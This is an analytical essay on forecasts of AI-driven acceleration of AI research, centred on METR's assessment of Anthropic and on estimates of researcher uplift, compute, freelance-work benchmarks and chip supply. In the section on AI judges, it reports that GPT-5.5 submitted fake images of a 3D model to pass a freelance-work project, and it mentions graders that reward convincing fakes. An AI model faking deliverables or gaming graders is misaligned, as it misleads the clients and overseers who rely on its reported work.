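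METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI may have sped up research by letting researchers test ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

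AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen concluded from early evidence from Epoch AI's own test that AI could not yet automate this work.

### How far can outsiders trust the estimate?

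Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

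Readers have only a benchmark result that supports a wide range of conclusions and the judgement of people who saw more. That judgement deserves some weight, because METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect this.

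Anthropic's public and private statements, taken together, also support METR's estimate. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. The company thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Anthropic's internal estimate was therefore close to METR's, and its public wording, though accurate, made the speedup sound further from two than it was.

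The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

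### From twice as fast to a 1.7x speedup from AI

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Taking 80% of a doubling in proportional terms gives 2<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.74. Either calculation matches the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report, a figure that had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive August forecast. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026.

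The result depends on two uncertain numbers, and METR's 80% is a guess. The next table shows the results for other values. The 44% comes from Tadepalli's argument about computing power, explained below.

| Overall acceleration | Speedup from AI if it causes 44% | Speedup from AI if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.40x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 1.88x | 2.60x |

If AI's contribution were 1.24x, it would be within the range Greenblatt had expected, and forecasters would have little reason to change their forecasts. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3x, so the November revision depends on the middle of METR's range being right.

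Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the evidence into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
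| Davidson's simple model | During 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The method based on the capabilities index assumes that each point gained must recently have multiplied uplift by a larger factor than the one before. Lifland and colleagues extended the rise in that factor in a straight line. They got December if staff had reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI had provided no meaningful automation a year earlier, because all the speedup must then have come since that time, making the trend steeper. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, so its date depends on one of the main points in dispute.

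The trend in automation relies on new company figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks. Some caution is justified because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and people still supervised the work.

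Two observations also don't determine the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 95% in about March 2027. The estimate of late 2027 lies between those dates. Leading all of today's research tasks also isn't quite the same as outperforming the world's best researchers.

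Nearly all the new data behind the six methods come from one company, so their agreement to within about a year and a half is weaker support than it sounds. The filtered model starts from METR's figure of 1.7x, and the trends in staff uplift and automation both use Anthropic's own reports. If Anthropic is unusual, or its acceleration has another cause, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

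### Cotra's calculation: how much faster must researchers work?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report or see the redacted parts. She calculated how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall progress.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had initially contributed two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened the range to 2–3x because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

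Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function and experiment compute stays on its old trend, research output grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of 2–3x:

2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and 3<sup>2</sup> = 9

An uplift of 4–9x would be enough at first, but sustaining the faster progress would require more, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute had roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Faster progress requires labour to grow faster too, which hiring can't provide. Cotra thinks the required uplift after several months of accelerated progress is perhaps 10x, though it could be much more or much less.

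Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger boost than having ten times as many colleagues.

Her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, the average reported uplift from the best internal model in October was about 12x. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their actual uplift would be about 8x. But the error could easily be much larger for people who use AI all day and no longer remember how long things took without it.

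Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress differ a lot. The figures for Greenblatt, the AI Futures Model and Anthropic come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's response to Anthropic's reported uplift of 4x in the spring.

| Estimate | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5x |
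| Cotra, when faster progress begins | 4–9x |
| AI Futures Model, by Greenblatt's reading | About 8x |
| Cotra, after months of faster progress | Perhaps 10x |
| Anthropic | About 40x |

The 40x figure comes from Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure. If it were right, even a true uplift of 12x could not explain a doubling, and much of the acceleration would have to come from something besides AI's help to researchers.

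Running Cotra's calculation backwards gives a rough check on how much had changed since the summer. Kwa's figure of 2.83x for the second quarter implies that algorithms were improving √2.83, or about 1.7, times as fast. Overall progress would then be 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on how much of it comes from algorithms. For overall progress to reach 1.7x by October, uplift would have had to increase a lot within a few months, which is not absurd if AI had also begun to help with work other than coding.

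### Did Anthropic also use more compute?

Cotra assumed that compute for experiments stayed on trend. Tadepalli's best objection is that this is unlikely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test would have strong reason to give them more chips.

In Greenblatt's model, having twice the usual amount of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI gives no extra help. It also lowers the uplift that AI has to provide. The model gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double:

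- with experiment compute on trend, labour uplift must be 2.5<sup>1 ÷ 0.55</sup> ≈ 5.3x
- with twice as much experiment compute, it must be (2.5 ÷ 2<sup>0.45</sup>)<sup>1 ÷ 0.55</sup> ≈ 3x

An uplift of 3x is much easier to believe than Cotra's 10x, and not far above Kwa's estimate for the spring.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from compute. If AI multiplies researchers' productivity and Anthropic increases research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for compute, with the other 20% due to something else.

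This assumes that Anthropic could keep adding research compute at the same cost. In practice it would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, so each addition would probably cost more than the last. The company would then add less compute, which would raise AI's share. But by Tadepalli's numbers, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

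Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably count the benefit. But the distinction still matters for forecasting, because an acceleration that relied heavily on extra chips should be harder to repeat. A better model can help every researcher as soon as it is ready, while a company can't keep doubling its experiment compute by moving chips from elsewhere. Mowshowitz noted METR's conclusion that it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

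### What would researchers give up to keep their AI?

Tadepalli also doubts that Anthropic's researchers were anywhere near 7 or 12 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, making researchers 7x faster multiplies research output by 7<sup>0.55</sup>, or 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute would cancel that gain, as would losing 98% of the researchers. The second figure is so high because adding people helps much less than making the same people faster. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept either loss in exchange for a 7x speedup.

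OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Each answer can be converted into an uplift:

- giving up 30% of compute implies 0.7<sup>−0.45 ÷ 0.55</sup> ≈ 1.34x
- giving up 40% of headcount implies 0.6<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 1.29x, if doubling the staff is worth about as much as making everyone 1.4 times as fast

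An uplift of 1.3x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.10x to 1.12x. The two answers agree closely, which is some evidence that people understood what they were trading. It's also hard to see how OpenAI's researchers could get 1.3x from AI while Anthropic's get 12x.

However, the OpenAI survey left out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, because researchers were comparing the newest AI with that older model, which could already do a lot of coding. If GPT-5.2 alone gave a 2x speedup, the total would be about 2.6x. The questions also differed in form. As Tadepalli points out, people may vote for "12x" but hesitate to say that they have become 1,100% more productive. They may also hesitate to imagine firing 40% of their team. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be only a little higher than the OpenAI survey implies.

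### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic might also have accelerated because it adopted late what OpenAI had adopted early. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed this in the spring as one of the possible explanations for Claude Mythos's strong results, along with chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, and AI speeding up its own development. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute, and chance is hard to reconcile with the results of several later models.

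It remains a serious possibility that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist argued that this had been an acceleration at OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024). Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by about the same amount. So each company had roughly doubled its pace once, and nobody had attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which were not good enough then to help much.

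If this is right, METR compared Anthropic's new pace with a period when the company was slow to use a method its competitor already had. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow earlier period could exaggerate the acceleration. The analysis with all developers' models gave a lower estimate of 1.4x, as one would expect if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

But a similar change in slope doesn't prove a similar cause. METR, which had interviews and internal data, agreed that non-AI factors were important in late 2025, but claims that AI was sustaining the faster pace a year later. nostalgebraist's comparison uses public scores, which can't show whether the cause had changed by then.

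### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli had assumed that the companies with the best internal AI would pull ahead, and had stopped thinking of Google DeepMind as a contender. Six months before his post, DeepMind's public Gemini 3.5 Flash looked far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but by late November its newer Gemini models were competitive again. This recovery is only moderate evidence against a large speedup at the other companies. DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and Google's large supply of computing power could make up for weaker AI research assistants.

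According to Tadepalli, DeepMind's own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Either Anthropic has used AI to speed up its research much more than both competitors have, or METR's estimate is too high.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is Anthropic's quarterly research compute since early 2025, excluding final training runs. If that compute stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main objection fails and the required labour uplift is again close to Cotra's estimate. If it doubled relative to trend, AI's own contribution was much smaller. Publishing the figure would fit Anthropic's own proposal to disclose how it allocates compute. METR had planned to check the division between capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

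Future scores should help distinguish a one-time change from a feedback loop, though perhaps not quickly. Suppose the old pace was 15 index points a year. If Anthropic stays at twice that pace, it will gain 15 points in six months and 30 in a year. If the pace instead rises steadily from two to four times the old one over the year, it will gain about 19 points in six months and 45 in a year. The four-point difference at six months is smaller than Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone, which is about seven points wide. Benchmarks might therefore not distinguish the two cases until late 2027, when several of the new forecasts expect SAR to have arrived. It could take longer, since Anthropic's models already get most questions right on many of the tests.

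Experiments inside companies could give an answer sooner. A company could randomly restrict some research teams to last year's model for a month, then compare their results with those of teams using the newest one. It could also vary compute budgets to show how much of the gains came from extra chips. In METR's pilot, people accepted an older model for eight hours, but a month would be a much greater sacrifice, and refusals could spoil the experiment, as they did METR's 2025 study.

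An easier test would be to ask Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's question about how much of their compute they would give up to keep the newest model. If they would give up only 30%, their 12x figure is probably an exaggeration. If they would give up 90%, either Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research or its employees are much more enthusiastic about it. The experiment with restricted teams would show which explanation is right.

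## Would automated AI research lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything?

Most of the evidence that moved forecasts in 2026 concerns AI research, but AGI would also have to be good at law, medicine, management and nearly every other kind of cognitive work. The date of AGI therefore depends on how soon Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would follow a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The usual reason to expect a short gap, which Mowshowitz gives, is that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI.

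Suppose one of the November forecasters gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance, the middle of the group's 35–65% range. TED-AI then arrives before 2028 in two-thirds of the cases in which SAR does (0.50 ÷ 0.75). If SAR typically comes in July 2027, TED-AI must usually follow within about six months. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on the filtered AI Futures Model to date milestones after SAR. Davidson's simple model, which assumes a software explosion, reaches superintelligence in about a year.

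The forecasters adjusted the model's results by hand in August. Halstead gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder (AC) and TED-AI, because real research may have steps that the model leaves out and that can't happen in parallel. He also capped the interval at two, five or ten years in most simulations, to allow for AI speeding up chip design and production. Lifland shortened the model's takeoff for a similar reason. He also worried that data might run short, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, but he accounted for this by moving AC later. Neither forecaster lengthened the last step to TED-AI to allow for a possible lack of data about other professions, which is where most critics expect the difficulty.

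METR's report can't settle this. As Tadepalli points out, people who forecast late dates usually accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that AI that beats experts at everything would quickly follow, and METR collected no evidence about that. Suppose two people both raise their chance of SAR in 2027 from 10% to 60%. One thinks TED-AI has an 80% chance of following within the year, so their chance of TED-AI in 2027 rises from 8% to 48%. The other thinks it has a 10% chance, so theirs rises from 1% to 6%.

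For the gap to last only months, automated researchers must be able to improve AI at any skill and quickly collect or simulate the necessary data and feedback. The essential steps must also not depend on physical or social processes that run at their own pace.

### Does better AI research improve every skill?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it practises and at little else. He bases this on how companies now train their models. Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure. Reed doubts that automating AI research would end this piecemeal work.

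Automated AI research would make this work much faster, though. Suppose a profession needs 5,000 such fixes. One engineer would take almost a century, while 1,000 AI engineers working at ten times human speed would take half a week. But they couldn't find the 5,000 failures that quickly, because that requires seeing the AI attempt the job.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a related argument for later dates that Patel made in 2025. He had tried using AI for short, self-contained language tasks and rated it five out of ten. A new employee might start out worse but would improve with feedback and experience, whereas the AI stayed the same. Patel thought people were useful mainly because they build up knowledge of their job this way.

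People also learn from far less data than AI models do. By Patel's estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (roughly, words) by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He had not withdrawn his observation, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he noted that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. However, he had come to think that companies could automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers fix the learning problem.

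One reason he gave is that AI research has measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another is that methods invented for one purpose tend to work for others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

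Patel also cited a study, which he had funded, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. This doesn't necessarily favour the sceptics, because most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so automated researchers presumably could too.

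Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people can use it to learn string theory. An AI with no experience of legal work might therefore still have an excellent method for learning it.

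Reed replies that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method is best. Forethought answers that the digital world already has plenty of variety. A company could develop a method on mathematics and code, then test it on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and outdated government IT systems.

That seems a good answer about testing, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the method. People learn from little data, so it is possible, but Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. Patel's own finding that most gains came from better data suggests that progress in learning efficiency has been modest. The case for a short gap therefore depends on automated researchers succeeding where human researchers have not done well.

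Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development (interview in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main reason is that automation would rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labour (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

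Christiano argues that people could have little chance of competing with even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so on this view it wouldn't need to know every profession from the start. Reed, by contrast, expects a system trained only in a data centre to do about as well as he does at the board game *Twilight Imperium*, where he prepares for weeks and his plans collapse by the second round.

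### The Remote Labor Index

If AI's gains in coding and research carry over to other work, its abilities should already be broadening. The best evidence on this comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

An AI agent receives a client's brief and files and must complete the project alone. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, uses three evaluators and decides by majority vote. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

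| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The earlier figures come from *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on the Center for AI Safety's July results.

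An S-shaped curve through the first and last results reaches 95% near the end of 2027, about when the early forecasts expect TED-AI. But a 95% score would fall well short of TED-AI. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average and were worth about $144,000 in total, or about $21 an hour. The index therefore compares AI with competent freelancers, while TED-AI must match the best people in each field.

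Changes in the test setup probably explain some of the increase. By July, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. Having the work checked is fair, since human freelancers check theirs too, but the models alone improved by less than the table suggests.

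Scale Labs also reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it looks, because nearly every project failed in the results reported with it. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Agreement would be much more informative if measured now, when some systems pass about four projects in ten.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. When a senior researcher tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task. By October, the best models were scoring 65% on a larger set of tasks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

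Both tests are evidence against the idea that AI is improving only at code and mathematics. They can't show that an SAR would spread those gains to every field within months, because no SAR exists yet and AI companies may have trained their models specifically for this kind of work. The index also casts doubt on using time horizons to forecast ability outside software, because 新智元 reports that the link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI did not hold across the index's projects.

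### Work that a computer can't mark

Lee compares office work to robotics in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor doesn't react to it. Hammering is harder to learn this way, since a small error in the simulated friction can leave the robot with a grip that fails with a real hammer. Lee thinks programming and mathematics are like walking, because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Most other white-collar work depends on how people respond, which is almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

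Even within software, AI seems to do much better on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at four months per doubling. Since a computer can check most of METR's tasks too, the gap between the most easily checked software tasks and a lawyer's work is probably larger.

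Companies could try using AI to judge the work. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index by calibrating AI judges on older models and then using them on newer ones. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

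A roughly correct ranking might be enough to choose between two versions of an AI. Training needs a more accurate one, because it rewards whatever the judge prefers, including convincing fakes. Reed makes the same point about SWE-bench, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts.

An SAR would be a better judge than today's models. By definition, it would also have research taste, which is hard to score, so its arrival would show that AI can learn at least one hard-to-score skill. But researchers can check their taste by running experiments on the company's own computers, while a manager has no equivalent way to find out whether a reorganisation worked.

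### Data inside other professions

Reed argues that for most jobs, AI companies have descriptions of the work but no record of people doing it. There are many books and articles about negotiation, for example, but few recordings of negotiators weighing up their next offer. Learning more efficiently doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

Forethought thinks companies could collect this data quickly. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Today's training methods need far more than that, but it would be several careers' worth for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person.

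Getting permission to use the data may be harder than recording it. Many businesses depend on knowledge their competitors lack, and AI companies now attract them by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests that an AI company could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private version that works only for that client. The private version seems more realistic, but AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't combine data from many firms. Employees might also refuse to help train their replacements.

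Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The explosion itself would take time, and data problems could slow it. When AI invents a new technique, for example, there are no textbooks or years of online discussion to train the next model on. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the explosion's length, but a doubling could easily move TED-AI from 2027 into 2028.

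Some information can't be obtained in advance. For example, Reed argues that nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until it is on sale, so no simulation can include their reaction. But this limits human experts too, and TED-AI only has to match them. Human experts have spent years watching customers react, though, and an AI would need that experience or a substitute for it.

### A trial lawyer better than the best

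Suppose a company with an SAR wants an AI that plans and argues court cases better than any person, with a human lawyer speaking for it where the rules require one.

| What the AI needs | What automated research speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of statutes, rulings and transcripts | Nearly all of it, since the material is text | Obtaining records that aren't public |
| Skill at drafting arguments and questions | Building exercises and AI graders | Having experienced lawyers check the graders |
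| Practice with witnesses and jurors | Running millions of simulated trials | Checking that simulated jurors behave like real ones |
| Judgement about when to settle | Learning from fewer examples | Persuading clients and firms to share confidential files |
| Knowledge of what wins | Analysing the results | Waiting for verdicts |

Verdicts are the slowest part. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the similar example of helping a candidate win an election, where the result may take months or years and nobody can rerun the campaign thousands of times to see which decision mattered. If the AI's advice raised a client's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a standard experiment (with an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm) would need about

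7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,560

trials with the advice, and as many without it. All these trials could run at once. But if a case takes a year to reach a verdict, the experiment takes at least a year, however fast the AI researchers work. Correcting the AI and testing it again takes another.

Mock trials would shorten some of this, because paid jurors can hear a condensed case and decide it in a day. Mock trials would be less useful for learning how an opponent behaves over months of negotiation.

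The best lawyers never had 3,000 controlled trials to learn from, though. If 1,000 trial lawyers each took two cases a year to a verdict, recording them for four months would cover about 670 verdicts. With that much experience, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might surpass the best lawyers long before anyone could prove it from win rates, but one that learned as today's models do would probably need years of real cases.

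The definition of TED-AI allows three months of preparation, so an AI could qualify before it had learned any law, provided it could learn the job in that time. Without that allowance, TED-AI before 2028 looks much less likely. Most of the November methods put SAR in July 2027 or later, which leaves less than six months to collect the recordings, negotiate access to confidential files and train on them.

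## If AGI comes by 2028, which estimates change most: compute, algorithms or revenue?

If AGI arrives by 2028, estimates of how fast algorithms improve would have to change more than estimates of compute or revenue. Companies can't get many more chips by then than suppliers already plan to make, and revenue could stay far below what AGI would be worth.

### The supply of chips

Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have added about 10 million that year.

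The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, as Epoch AI reports. At that rate, companies would add 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 62.5 million in 2027. If no chips went out of use, the stock at the end of 2027 would be

15 + 25 + 62.5 = 102.5 million

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, predicted almost exactly this.

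| End of year | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, extended at 2.5-fold growth in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 102.5 million |

AGI by 2028 wouldn't require a new estimate of the world's chip supply. *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027 with about as many chips as the current trend would provide.

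It would also be hard to get many more chips. Dean expected growth to be limited by the production of high-bandwidth memory and by the packaging of that memory with processors. Manufacturers need time to build new lines for both, and the chips then need data centres and electricity. Even if manufacturers sold 20% more computing power in 2027 than the trend predicts, the stock at the end of the year would be only 12% larger, or 0.05 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

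Compute estimates for 2028 could change more, in either direction. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales is already slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Investment is also close to Dean's forecast of $600 billion in worldwide spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected AI investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, though some of that pays for leases and maintenance. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June, Epoch AI found that five of the largest investors were on track, by the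 third quarter, to be spending more on capital projects than their businesses brought in. They would then need to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending.

### One company's share

A single company can increase its computing power faster than the world does by taking a larger share. Dean expected the leading company's share to grow about 1.5-fold a year, reaching 15–20% by the end of 2027. Combined with growth in the world's stock, this gives

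2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold growth a year

The companies' plans are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Dean expected the leading company to be using about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Dean had forecast $40 billion for the leading company in 2026.

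Spending can grow faster than computing power, though. In the spring, Todd noted that the price of renting compute had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Anthropic has also paid extra to get chips quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's amended share prospectus, which says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half its total compute spending. A company that needs more chips quickly can therefore get them, but mostly by outbidding other users.

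Long-term contracts won't help much by 2027. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, only slightly more than the company was already spending. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would use up the whole amount by early 2029.

Running AGI would probably be easier than creating it. In the year to mid-2026, computing power grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips are better suited to running them. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million copies of a frontier model running at once. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. AGI might need more computation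 per copy than today's models, but capacity for tens of millions of copies leaves a wide margin.

### Smaller training runs than the scenario's

The most uncertain compute figure is the size of the largest training runs, because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which it estimates used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

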